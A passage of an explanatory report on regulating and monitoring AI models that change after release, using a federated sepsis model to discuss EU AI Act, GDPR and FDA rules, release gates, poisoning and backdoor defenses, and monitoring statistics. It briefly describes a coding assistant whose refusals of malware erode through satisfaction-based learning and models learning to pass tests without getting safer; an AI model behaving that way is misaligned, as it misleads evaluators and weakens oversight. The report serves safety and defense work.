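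The company also needs to know how much computation the original model used. If it can't find out or estimate this, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^23 operations for a model without systemic risk and a third of 10^25 for a model with it. In this example, the threshold would fall from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22, and the running total would cross it in about ten weeks.

The main weakness of the one-third test is that it measures the computation used in training instead of the training's effect on behavior. Fine-tuning on the few examples that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor would use negligible computation. In principle, a small modification could still count as a significant change, since the one-third figure is only an indication. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when"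 they exceed one third. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. If it doesn't become one, Orrick infers that the original provider is still responsible for keeping the documentation up to date, including for changes others made. The Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the original provider about those changes, so Orrick recommends contracts that require the modifier to report them promptly and that allow audits.

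The rules for high-risk systems apply regardless of the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes a general-purpose model and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants is still the provider of that tool.

### Joint control of personal data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, duties fall mostly on the controller. The French data protection authority (CNIL) defines the controller as whoever decides why and how to use personal data, in *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*. Organisations that decide these things together are joint controllers and, according to CNIL's *AI system development*, must define each one's obligations. CNIL gives the example of hospitals that share a federated learning protocol.

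Which parties are joint controllers in the sepsis example depends on who made the decisions. If the ten hospitals agreed to build the model, chose the protocol and hired the vendor only to run the server on their instructions, they would be joint controllers and the vendor would be their processor, a party that handles data on someone else's behalf. But if the vendor designed the protocol and uses the updates to improve a product it sells to others, it has its own purpose and would probably be a joint controller with the hospitals for the training. A hospital that buys the finished model and contributes nothing to the training would not be a joint controller for it, but would be a controller of its own patients' data.

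The vendor can't avoid this just because it never sees a patient's record. In a 2018 case about a Facebook fan page, the Court of Justice held that joint controllers don't all need access to the data.

Under the European Union guide to federated learning, model updates are personal data if someone could extract information about an individual from them. The guide recommends assessing this case by case when designing the system. Even if the updates aren't personal data, each hospital still processes personal data when it trains the model on its patients' records, so it needs a legal basis and has to inform patients. The guide doesn't settle who the joint controllers are.

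Joint control does little to address bad updates. The guide distinguishes the quality of training data from the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Hospital 7's recoded blood results could describe every patient correctly and still cause errors in the shared model. The hospitals have to write a joint-controller agreement anyway, so they could include a duty to report such changes.

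### The same roles in the United States

In the United States, the sepsis vendor would be a manufacturer if the model counted as a medical device. A hospital would have ten working days to tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death that the device may have caused. It would normally report a serious injury only to the manufacturer. A hospital that significantly changed the device's performance, safety specifications or intended use could become a "remanufacturer", much as a European hospital can become a provider. As in the EU, a research hospital that only sent updates would fall outside these roles, because it would neither use the finished device nor change it directly.

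## Agreeing in advance how far the model may change

In both the EU and the US, how regulators treat a change to a model depends largely on whether it was planned before the model went on sale. The sepsis vendor issues a new version every month. If regulators treated each version as a new product, the vendor would need twelve approvals a year, but if they ignored the changes, the original approval would soon describe a model that no hospital still used. The usual compromise is a change plan, approved before release, that lists which later changes the vendor may make and how it will test each one.

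### Why an approval goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that refuses to write malicious software when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to its refusals and say they work in security, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from whether users are satisfied, it learns that it should usually comply when people object. After thousands of such conversations, it may refuse far less often, even though nobody has attacked it. Six months after the evaluators wrote their report, it no longer describes the assistant accurately.

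Constant testing would not fully solve this. A model that learns from all its interactions also learns from the tests, and it may get better at passing them without getting safer. It is therefore better to test a saved checkpoint, whose weights do not change, and to keep the test material out of the training data.

For *AI Impermanence* (2025), Brecker, Lins and colleagues interviewed engineers, researchers and auditors about assessing systems that change. They concluded that AI systems change by accident, through updates or by design, and that assessors find it hard to tell intended changes from unintended ones. One of their examples shows the harm in banning updates. The grocery delivery company Instacart used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. In March 2020 its accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, because the pandemic had suddenly changed what people bought. Instacart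 had to adjust the model's training quickly, and a plan that froze the model would have kept its accuracy at 61%.

### What the AI Act lets a provider plan

Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification, even if it stays with the hospital already using it. The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must also have covered those changes. In July 2026 the European Union rewrote another part of Article 43 but did not change this exemption.

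The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a model whose weights change by themselves during use better than one that engineers retrain and release every month. The sepsis vendor needs a plan whether or not it relies on the exception. It may not need the exception, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment.

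The plan also needs limits. Schnurr reads the Act as requiring later changes to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A promise to "retrain monthly on new hospital data" sets no limit. A usable plan might require every version to catch at least 92% of sepsis cases overall and at least 88% at each hospital, with no more than a stated number of false alarms.

Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment, and that their choice affects who has to do reassessments later. If the vendor's plan covers children's wards from the start, Hospital 3 can use the model there without becoming a provider, but the vendor has to show that the model works for children before it sells any copies. A narrower plan means less work for the vendor and more for any hospital that wants to use the model beyond what the plan covers.

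The approval can be weak because some providers grant it themselves. An outside body usually assesses medical devices, but the providers of most systems listed in Annex III assess their own. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants can therefore write its change plan, approve it and decide whether each update falls within it. An authority may disagree later, but customers would be wise to ask for the plan before they buy.

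If a change falls outside the plan, the provider does not have to repeat every test. Schnurr cites the EU's general guidance on product rules, which doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This guidance is easier to apply to a machine with separate parts than to a neural network, where one update may alter all the weights. If the vendor retrained the model on new blood results, it would have to test the model's handling of vital signs again before it could credibly claim that this was unaffected.

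### Feedback loops and poisoning under Article 15

Any plan must also comply with the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and providers to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. If the vendor declares that its model catches 94% of cases and the ninth version catches 92%, the hospitals are relying on an outdated figure even though the plan allowed the drop. The vendor should update the instructions with each version.

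For systems that keep learning, developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring tool that is biased against applicants from one group. If the employer retrains it on its own past decisions, the bias grows. The legal wording fits the hiring tool better than the sepsis model, because the sepsis model's warnings can be sound and still produce misleading records when doctors act on them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses "feedback loop" in a broader sense, which would cover the sepsis model too. A careful vendor would plan for both kinds of loop.

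Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Its general security rule concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties", so it doesn't clearly cover a malicious insider at a hospital in the group, which has permission to send updates. The list of measures against poisoning, however, doesn't specify who the attacker is. Hospital 7's unreported coding change comes under a separate duty to make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, because it isn't an attack. The vendor can use many of the same tests for outside attacks, malicious insiders and unreported changes like this one.

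### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US equivalent is the "predetermined change control plan". The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI in August 2025, as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts that the agency recommends:

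| Part of the plan | Example for the sepsis model |
|---|---|
| The planned modifications | Monthly retraining on the ten hospitals' records, with no new inputs and no new groups of patients |
| The method for developing, validating and implementing them | Rules for accepting updates, the test records and pass marks, and the order in which hospitals receive a new version |
| An assessment of their impact | What a rise in false alarms or missed cases would do to patients, and how the vendor would limit the harm |

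Once the FDA has cleared or approved a device together with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The device design company StarFish Medical writes in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that a plan is only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and that the FDA must still review changes outside the plan. The guidance is not legally enforceable, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, so a manufacturer could propose a different arrangement.

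There seems to be no public example of an approved plan that lets a device keep learning by itself after release, so a company proposing one would apparently have no precedent to show the FDA. The sepsis vendor's monthly versions are easier to plan for, because people train, test and release each one.

### Planned changes that still cause harm

A plan may allow a change that harms some of the people it affects. When the retailer in Schnurr's example retrains its recruitment tool on recent applications, the tool's performance may shift between groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy means the share of applicants whom the tool ranks correctly:

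| Applicants | Number | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 900 | 80% | 82% |
| 50 and over | 100 | 80% | 72% |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 81% |

This would count as an improvement under a plan that required only overall accuracy to hold steady. Accuracy for the older applicants falls eight points, but there are too few of them to pull the average down. The plan needs a separate limit for each group the provider has reason to worry about, and enough test cases in each group to check whether the limit is met.

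Schnurr's example of four linked hospital systems is harder because the update to the risk estimates is an improvement and falls within an approved plan. The ward's alarm system relies on those estimates. It reacts to small changes in high-risk patients but waits for larger ones in low-risk patients to spare the staff false alarms.

Suppose the update correctly lowers an elderly patient's estimated risk from 12% to 8%, and the alarm system treats anything under 10% as low. The alarm system now applies relaxed thresholds to that patient, so it waits longer before raising an alarm. Its vendor had tested those thresholds on patients whom the old version rated as low-risk, and few of them were elderly. The alarms also feed a system that helps allocate intensive care beds, so a late alarm could delay a bed.

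Neither vendor would discover this by testing only its own product. The hospital could discover it by running the alarm system on past patients twice, once with the old risk estimates and once with the new ones. To do that, it needs the new version of the risk system before the update goes live. The change plan for that system should therefore include a notice period, and the hospital should keep a list of which systems use outputs from others.

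### A release gate

Limits in a plan are useful only if something stops a version that breaks them. A release gate is a fixed series of checks that every new version must pass. For the sepsis model it could work like this:

1. Screen the contributions. The vendor asks each hospital whether its coding or equipment has changed, checks that it used the agreed training settings and caps the size of its update. If the vendor can see individual updates, it also looks for unusual ones. It leaves out anything doubtful until somebody has explained it.
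2. Train a candidate. The vendor combines the accepted updates away from the live system. It records which hospitals took part and how much each one counted.
3. Compare the candidate with the previous version and with the fixed baseline, the version that the regulator or assessor originally approved. All three run on the same patient records, which no hospital may use for training. The vendor looks at the results for each hospital and patient group, and includes records with each hospital's local codes in case they trigger a hidden fault.
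4. Release to a few users. The candidate first runs in the background at one or two hospitals, where staff don't see its scores. If it behaves as expected, those hospitals start using it while the others wait.
5. Name who signs. One person at the vendor approves the full release and records the test results, any doubts that testers raised and the reasons for overruling them.
6. Keep a version to restore. The vendor stores the last good checkpoint as well as the baseline, and practises switching back.

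The signature matters because test results rarely all agree. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was off, and the company released it anyway because the numbers looked good. A signer who had to write down why those doubts didn't matter might have made the same choice, but it would be clear who made it and on what evidence. It helps if the signer isn't also responsible for meeting the release date. Each hospital should also name a signer, whose signature can confirm that the hospital has read the results and told its staff about the new version, but not that it has checked the weights.

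Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but an old checkpoint is not always a safe backup. If a hospital changed its blood-result codes in March, a model version saved in February may misread the new codes. The vendor should test the saved version on current data before having to rely on it.

### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

Comparing each candidate with the previous version reveals sudden failures but can miss slow ones. Suppose the plan lets each update lose up to 0.5 percentage points in the share of sepsis cases caught, and 20 updates in a row lose that much:

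total loss = 20 × 0.5 = 10 points

A model that caught 94% of sepsis cases when it was approved now catches 84%, although all 20 of its updates passed. It misses 100 more patients in every 1,000 with sepsis. If the plan had also barred any version from falling more than 2 points below the approved one, the gate would have stopped the fifth update, which brought the total loss to 2.5 points.

The larger difference is also easier to measure. On a test set with 1,000 sepsis cases, the vendor could reasonably attribute a loss of 0.5 points (five patients) to chance, but not a loss of 10 points (100 patients).

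Regulators could also compare each version of a model with a baseline. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with automatic re-evaluation if it moves too far away. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, though this would add to the compliance burden. A vendor that already compares every version with the baseline should have little extra work, since it would have most of the figures needed.

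Comparisons with a fixed baseline become less reliable as medicine changes. If doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, some labels in the old test records become wrong, and a better model may score worse than the baseline. The vendor should then correct the labels, add records from recent patients and run the baseline again on the updated records. It should not replace the baseline itself without a new approval, because otherwise it could reset the count whenever the losses approached the limit.

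### When a new version arrives every five hours

A vendor with a monthly cycle can spend two weeks on its gate. Cursor's coding model can change every five hours, which makes outside audits much less informative:

checkpoints in a week = 7 × 24 hours / 5 hours = 33.6

An auditor who tests the current version once a week sees about one in 34 versions. If the company replaces a faulty version after two days, the auditor has about a 29% chance of testing it.

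Automatic tests can examine every checkpoint, but they sometimes fail a good one. If a test does this 1% of the time:

average time between false alarms = 5 hours / 0.01 = 500 hours ≈ 21 days

One wrongly blocked release every three weeks is tolerable, but a serious gate has many tests. With 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm per checkpoint is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. That would block a good version about once every 27 hours, and staff who see false alarms almost every day may start to ignore them.

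The company could repeat a failed test on fresh examples and block the release only if the model fails again. If the two results are independent, this reduces each test's false alarms from one in 100 checkpoints to one in 10,000. But it also lets more real faults through. A test that catches 90% of them on one run catches only 81% if two failures are required. For the most dangerous faults, it is probably better to block a version after one failure and accept the delays.

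An auditor can do more by checking the gate than by testing whichever version is live. For example, the auditor could repeat the tests on randomly chosen saved checkpoints, or submit a deliberately faulty version to see whether the gate stops it. The sepsis vendor can avoid most of these difficulties by updating less often. It may take days to confirm whether a patient had sepsis, so updating every five hours would bring little benefit.

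### Proving that contributions kept to the limits

In federated learning, screening is the weakest step of the gate because the vendor can't see the hospitals' records. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) describes how contributors could prove that they kept to agreed limits without revealing their data.

A hospital first sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its records and update without revealing them, so the hospital can't swap them later. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. In the basic version, the hospital proves that its updated model has an error below an agreed threshold on its own records. It also proves how many records it used, so it can't exaggerate the number to gain more weight in the average.

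The coordinator must also prove that it counted every recorded contribution exactly once, with the correct weight, and that the new model follows from them. An auditor who has the round's public messages can repeat all these checks later without access to any patient's data.

George and colleagues tested the effect of such limits on images of handwritten digits, with 100 simulated contributors and 100 rounds. In two of the rounds, a fifth of the contributors sent a model that always answered "0". Final accuracy was 49.4% when the coordinator enforced the error limit and 33.1% when it accepted everything. Both figures are poor for such an easy task, so the difference between them is the useful result.

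Another experiment limited how much a model could forget as it learned four tasks in turn. The model ended with 32.9% accuracy on the first task, compared with 18.8% without the limit, but its accuracy on the newest task was 21.4% instead of 28.5%. A strict change plan involves the same trade-off, since limits that protect old abilities can also hold back new ones.

The contributors do most of the computation. Proving the error limit took each of them about 80 seconds, and proving the forgetting limit took about nine minutes, while checking a proof took one to four seconds. The coordinator needed between two and nine and a half minutes for its own proof. Hospitals that update once a month could easily accommodate these times, but each proof covered only four tiny images, and George and colleagues generated them on a powerful server. They ran the accuracy experiments separately, without generating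 any proofs. Proofs for thousands of patient records and a realistic medical model could take far longer.

The proofs also don't show the vendor whether a hospital's data are genuine or representative, or whether it trained the model in the agreed way. A backdoor could pass the error limit if the hospital's records never contain the trigger. The coordinator could also leave out an update before it entered the record and still produce a valid proof. George and colleagues suggest a public log of submissions to prevent this.

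Privacy also limits what a hospital can prove. In the basic version, the coordinator sees each hospital's update. George and colleagues also built a version that keeps the updates encrypted, but in it contributors prove only that their updates are well formed and under a size cap. In Lian and colleagues' comparison, a size cap was the least effective defence against backdoors.

Hospital 7 could honestly pass the basic check after changing its codes, because the check measures the model's error on Hospital 7's own records, and a model trained on the new codes may fit those records very well. The vendor would have to test the combined model on other hospitals' patients to discover that it had started to miss sepsis in them.

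## Dividing the monitoring between the parties

A version that passes every test before release can still fail on the wards, so someone has to keep monitoring it. The vendor and the hospitals both have legal duties to do this. However, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

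### What each party can see and stop

| Party | Raw data | Single updates | Combined model | Local outcomes | Complaints | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor (coordinator) | No | Yes, unless secure aggregation hides them | Every version | Only what hospitals report | Those that hospitals pass on | Any release, for all ten hospitals |
| Hospital as contributor | Its own | Its own | Each version it receives | Only if it also uses the model | Only if it also uses the model | Its own updates |
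| Hospital as deployer | Its own patients' records | No | The scores it receives | Its own | From its own patients and staff | Its own use of the model |
| Outside auditor | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | If people know whom to contact | Only what a contract or law allows |
| Patient | Their own record | No | No | Their own | Their own | Usually nothing |

No party in this table can do all the monitoring alone. When the model misses a patient at Hospital 3, the staff can see how ill the patient is, but they don't know whether other hospitals have had similar cases. The vendor could compare the hospitals, but it may not hear about the patient.

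Patients may be the first to suffer from a fault, but they have little power to stop anything. Patients said in comments to the FDA, reported by the trade news site MedTech Dive, that they experience an AI device's errors as extra visits and tests. A patient who complains about needless antibiotics may not know that a model was involved, so the hospital has to check complaints against the model's alerts.

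*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) argues that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, settings and thresholds that shaped the result. If Hospital 3 stored only its patients' vital signs and scores, its records would not show which monthly version had missed a patient. The vendor's release dates might not show this either, because a hospital can install a version late.

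This gap is fairly easy to close for future cases. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that runs inside the hospital and logs the inputs, output, time, model version and clinician's response for every result. Clinicians can also record whether they agree with the result and what they did next. A hospital with these logs can explain its own part in a decision without waiting for the vendor, though it still can't see what other hospitals contributed to that version of the model.

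### Secure aggregation and the ways round it

Secure aggregation hides all individual updates from the vendor, including bad ones. Researchers have found several partial solutions, but each gives up some privacy or leaves some bad updates undetected.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses a method from medical testing, where a laboratory mixes several people's samples and tests the mixture. The coordinator puts contributors into overlapping groups and sees only the sum of each group's updates. It then tests each group's combined model on a small set of trusted data. If every group that includes Hospital 7 does badly and the others do well, Hospital 7 is the likely source of the problem.

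The groups need to be chosen so that the vendor can't work out any one contributor's update from the group sums. If one group contains Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 and another contains Hospitals 1, 2, 3 and 4, the vendor can subtract one sum from the other and recover Hospital 4's update. In their main experiments, Xhemrishi and colleagues assigned 15 contributors to eight overlapping groups of four, chosen so that no such calculation could reveal the combined update of fewer than four contributors. Each contributor's update is therefore hidden in a sum of four updates instead of 15.

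One test of the method used photographs of skin lesions, and four of the 15 contributors labeled melanomas as harmless moles. The resulting model made the same mistake on 34% of melanomas without a defense and on 19% or 20% with the two versions of the method. Removing exactly the four attackers gave 20%. But the method also excluded some honest contributors whose data were unusual, and one version lowered the model's average accuracy across all types of lesion from 61.5% to 56.2%. So a hospital with rare kinds of patients could lose its influence on the model, even though those patients probably need it most.

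*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) keeps every update hidden but makes each contributor prove that its update is within agreed size limits, much like the encrypted version of George and colleagues' system. The coordinator leaves out any update that fails. Armadillo is fast, but its settings allow for at most 5% malicious contributors, and one malicious hospital in a group of ten is 10%. Size limits also do little against backdoors.

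*SLVR* (2025) adds a more useful test, which checks whether each contributor's model is more or less accurate than the previous shared model on other contributors' data. Several computers run the test together on encrypted data that none of them can read alone. Because the test uses data from other hospitals' patients, it might catch Hospital 7's coding change. However, an honest hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's could also fail.

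The coordinator can also ignore the updates and ask contributors how well the combined model works. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), contributors test the model on their own data and send back only a number that measures its error. The coordinator uses these numbers to adjust the reputations of the last round's participants, and chooses contributors with good reputations for the next round. This would suit a network of thousands of phones better than a group of ten hospitals that all take part every month, since the hospitals' reputations would all rise or fall together. The method also relies on contributors to report their errors honestly.

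Hospitals may distrust the vendor as well as one another. George and colleagues' proofs let an auditor check the vendor's averaging, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) extends such checks to the filtering of unusual updates. Outsiders can't see individual updates or learn how many the filter rejected. Across the poisoning attacks tested, the model lost less than 4% accuracy on average. But the vendor, as coordinator, can still read every update, so the method protects hospitals from the vendor's miscalculations without keeping their updates private from it.

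With current methods, the ten hospitals therefore have to decide how much privacy to give up for better checks. If they don't trust the vendor with their updates but accept some inspection, they could use groups of four, or let an outside auditor inspect the updates and pass on only the total. Either way, they also need to monitor what the model does on the wards.

### What one hospital can notice and what the group can notice

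The simplest check on the live model is to count how many sepsis cases it catches. Suppose it normally catches 90%, each of the ten hospitals has 20 sepsis cases a month, and a bad update lowers the rate to 85%. The model then misses an average of one more patient a month at each hospital, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

A one-sided 5% test sets an alarm level that an unchanged model would fall below in only 5% of months. If a bell curve approximates the variation due to chance, then for n cases:

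alarm level = 0.90 − 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / n)

chance of noticing = Φ((alarm level − p) / √(p × (1 − p) / n))

Here p is the true detection rate after the fall, and Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. For one hospital with 20 cases, the alarm level is 79% and the chance of noticing the fall is Φ(−0.76), or about 22%. An exact calculation gives 17%, because the number of patients caught must be a whole number. If the hospitals pool their 200 cases, the alarm level rises to 86.5% and the chance of noticing the fall is Φ(0.60), or about 73%.

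Pooling is much less effective when only one hospital has the problem, because the other nine still catch 90% and the combined rate falls only to 89.5%. The table also includes a severe fault, in which detection at one hospital drops to 60%.

| Problem | Chance that an affected hospital notices in a month | Chance that the pooled test notices |
|---|---|---|
| All ten hospitals fall to 85% | 22% | 73% |
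| One hospital falls to 85% | 22% | 8% |
| One hospital falls to 60% | 96% | 42% |

The 8% is hardly above the test's 5% false-alarm rate. Central and local monitoring therefore can't replace each other. The vendor's pooled figures are good for detecting a small decline that affects everybody, while a hospital's own figures are better for detecting a serious fault on its own wards.

Nobody is likely to find a small decline at a single hospital quickly. The hospital would need ten months of its own cases to reach the 73% chance of detection that the group has in one month, and by then the model would have missed about ten more patients. Testing all ten hospitals separately doesn't solve this. If each runs its own 5% test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Stricter tests that keep the group's chance of a false alarm to 5% would detect the small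 decline at one hospital only about 6% of the time.

Clinicians can do better than these tests by reading the records of missed patients. If four missed patients all had blood tested on the same new analyser, a doctor might see the connection long before the monthly totals crossed an alarm level. The doctor would also need to know about patients whom the staff treated early after a warning, since some of them never develop sepsis and so are not counted.

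### Failures that averages hide

Oh and Bui use the term "silent failures" for declines in a model's behavior that are hard to detect because federated learning limits what anyone can see. They list six kinds:

- Training on skewed local data makes a bias worse.
- The model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy.
- Performance becomes more uneven between contributors.
- Narrow local training damages general abilities or safety behavior.
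- The model does badly on data unlike what a contributor trained it on.
- Safety behavior or factual reliability wears away over many rounds.

An average can hide such a failure, as with the older applicants in the recruitment example. Suppose the model catches 90% of cases at every hospital. After an update, it catches 91% at nine hospitals and 81% at the tenth. The average is still 90%, but the standard deviation between hospitals has risen from zero to three percentage points. Oh and Bui propose this standard deviation as the measure of unevenness.

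Combined figures can also hide errors in the model's confidence. Suppose it gives a 30% risk of sepsis to equal numbers of patients at two hospitals, and 20% develop it at the first and 40% at the second. The combined rate is 30%, exactly as predicted, but doctors relying on the model are treating too many patients at the first hospital and missing some at the second.

Oh and Bui examined 12 sets of standard tests and found none that covered both federated training and the full range of these failures. The six federated sets mostly measured the system's performance, and none tested whether confidence matched accuracy. The six for ordinary models tested behavior more thoroughly but assumed direct access to the model. Oh and Bui acknowledge that their ratings involve judgment, and they did not measure how often silent failures occur. They wrote mainly about large general-purpose models that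 contributors adapt with add-on weights. But an average can hide poor results at one hospital for the sepsis model too, so the vendor should look at each hospital's live results separately, as it does with the tests before release.

### Contributors who game the measures

Hospitals have a reason to look good once the vendor compares them. Suppose the vendor offers cheaper licences to hospitals whose updates raise the model's score on a published test. A hospital could then train on cases that resemble the test and leave out difficult patients.

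*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) simulates something similar with 30 contributors and pictures of ten types of clothing. The public test covered only five types. Nine contributors dropped the other five from their training and overfitted to the test.

| Measure | All contributors honest | 30% gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the five public types | 86.8% | 97.2% |
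| Accuracy on all ten types | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on the five hidden types | 89.8% | 86.2% |

A coordinator that watched the public score and the overall accuracy would have thought the model was improving, because the damage showed up only in the hidden types. Gaming differs from poisoning because these contributors were pursuing the score that the coordinator rewarded and didn't want to harm the model.

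One remedy for gaming is to measure more of what matters. When Kim and colleagues gave the neglected types 60% of the weight in the public score, gaming reduced accuracy on those types by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.2 when they had no weight. Checking some of the contributors directly also helped. In a test with six patterns of gaming, auditing 10% of the contributors caught every pattern that crossed the researchers' threshold for harm and raised one false alarm. However, the simulated auditor could measure each audited contributor's true results, and a real auditor would need access to patients' records to do this.

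Keeping the tests secret has drawbacks. In a simpler simulation with no actual model, Kim and colleagues reduced the weight of public tests from 100% to 20%. This brought the official score closer to the true benefit, but the benefit fell by about a tenth and participation dropped from 67% to 60%. Hospitals may be less willing to contribute if they can't see how the vendor judges them. It would be reasonable to tell them what the secret tests cover without showing them the cases.

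Kim and colleagues also warn that adding random noise to updates, a common privacy measure, can make gaming more harmful. Their main figure for the harm doubled from 5.5% to 11% at the highest noise level. But that figure compares the noisy model with one trained without noise, so it includes accuracy lost to the noise itself. When both models had the same noise, the damage from gaming rose only from 5.4 to 6.3 percentage points, which is a weak reason to give up privacy.

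### Four ways to divide the work

| Who leads | What speaks for it | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | It sees every version and the pooled results, and can restore an old version everywhere | Hospitals have to send their results, and the vendor judges its own product | The average looks steady while staff at one hospital report missed cases |
| Each hospital | Its staff see the patients and can stop using the model at once | Ten monitoring teams, which small hospitals may be unable to afford | All ten get slightly worse, but no hospital's figures look unusual |
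| Vendor and hospitals together | Each watches what it can see best | Common definitions, data transfers and a detailed contract | Each assumes the other is checking, or the alarm reaches someone who can't act |
| An independent monitor | It has no product to defend and can keep its tests secret | Fees, access to confidential data and slower decisions | Its certificate stays valid while hospitals are giving up on the model |

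Many hospitals would prefer vendors to lead the monitoring. In 2025 the FDA asked how to measure AI devices in real use, and the American Hospital Association replied for its nearly 5,000 members in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025). According to MedTech Dive, hospitals called for monitoring standards for vendors and warned that some rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI themselves. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring instead of clinicians. Rotalinti and colleagues report that emerging guidance likewise gives manufacturers the main responsibility. Hospitals have an interest in avoiding the cost, but they are right that a hospital with 20 cases a month can't detect a small decline in performance by itself.

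Other guidance gives hospitals more of the work. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have published joint guidance on using AI in healthcare. According to a summary by the law firm Katten, *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the guidance recommends that hospitals name who is responsible for monitoring each tool and match the checks to the risk. This makes sense for problems on a hospital's own wards, but ten hospitals with the same fault would each have to search for it separately.

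*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that developers track drift and system stability while the organisations using the system monitor its effects on clinical work and users' safety. It warns that separate data systems may limit monitoring across organisations. The professional association ISACA suggests a similar division, modelled on cloud computing, and compares the developer to a car manufacturer and the customer to a driver. The comparison doesn't quite fit federated learning because, unlike a driver, a hospital that contributes updates also changes the model other hospitals use. It therefore has a responsibility to those hospitals as well as to its own patients.

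Shared monitoring depends heavily on the contract. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) recommends agreements that cover version records, audit logs, approval of updates, incident reports and which institution must correct a problem. If the contract doesn't name that institution, Hospital 3 and the vendor could both know about a fault and each wait for the other to act.

The case for an independent monitor is strongest where the vendor and the hospitals would both prefer not to find a problem. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes making outside verification a condition for buying and continuing to use a clinical AI system. AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025), a newsletter from the US medical informatics association, supports sharing data between institutions for combined reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) suggests registries that follow AI systems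 across time, settings and populations. A registry could compare products from several vendors, which no vendor could do alone. But it would need staff and funding, and Rotalinti and colleagues point out that regulators typically don't monitor devices continuously themselves.

For the ten hospitals, sharing the monitoring and adding a part-time auditor seems best. The vendor would monitor the pooled results, each hospital would monitor the results for its own patients, and the auditor would check both a few times a year. A company like Cursor can't expect thousands of individual users to run monthly tests, so it has to lead the monitoring, though it could pay an outsider to run secret tests.

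### A model division of duties

An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The contract between the vendor and the ten hospitals could divide the monitoring as follows. The numbers are illustrative and assume that the model normally catches 90% of sepsis cases. Where there are two thresholds, reaching the warning level starts an investigation and reaching the action level triggers the halt. Rotalinti and colleagues also describe this approach.

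| Measure | Who measures it, and how often | Threshold | Who receives the alarm | Who can halt what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 1,000 patients | Each hospital, weekly | 25% above or below its usual rate | Its ward leads and the vendor | The hospital can stop using the model |
| Sepsis cases caught at one hospital | That hospital, monthly, using its last 60 cases | Warning below 84%, action below 80% | Its safety lead and the vendor | The hospital stops using the model |
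| Sepsis cases caught at all ten hospitals | The vendor, monthly, from the hospitals' counts | Warning below 86.5%, action below 85% | The person who signs releases, and all ten hospitals | The vendor restores an earlier version everywhere |
| Changes in coding, equipment or definitions | Each contributor, before the change | Any change | The vendor | The vendor leaves out that hospital's updates until it has tested the change |
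| Size and effect of updates | The vendor, every round, singly or in groups | Outside the agreed limits | The person who signs releases, and the hospitals concerned | The vendor leaves out the updates or cancels the round |
| Death or serious injury after a missed warning | The treating hospital, immediately | One case | The vendor and the authorities | The hospital can stop using the model |
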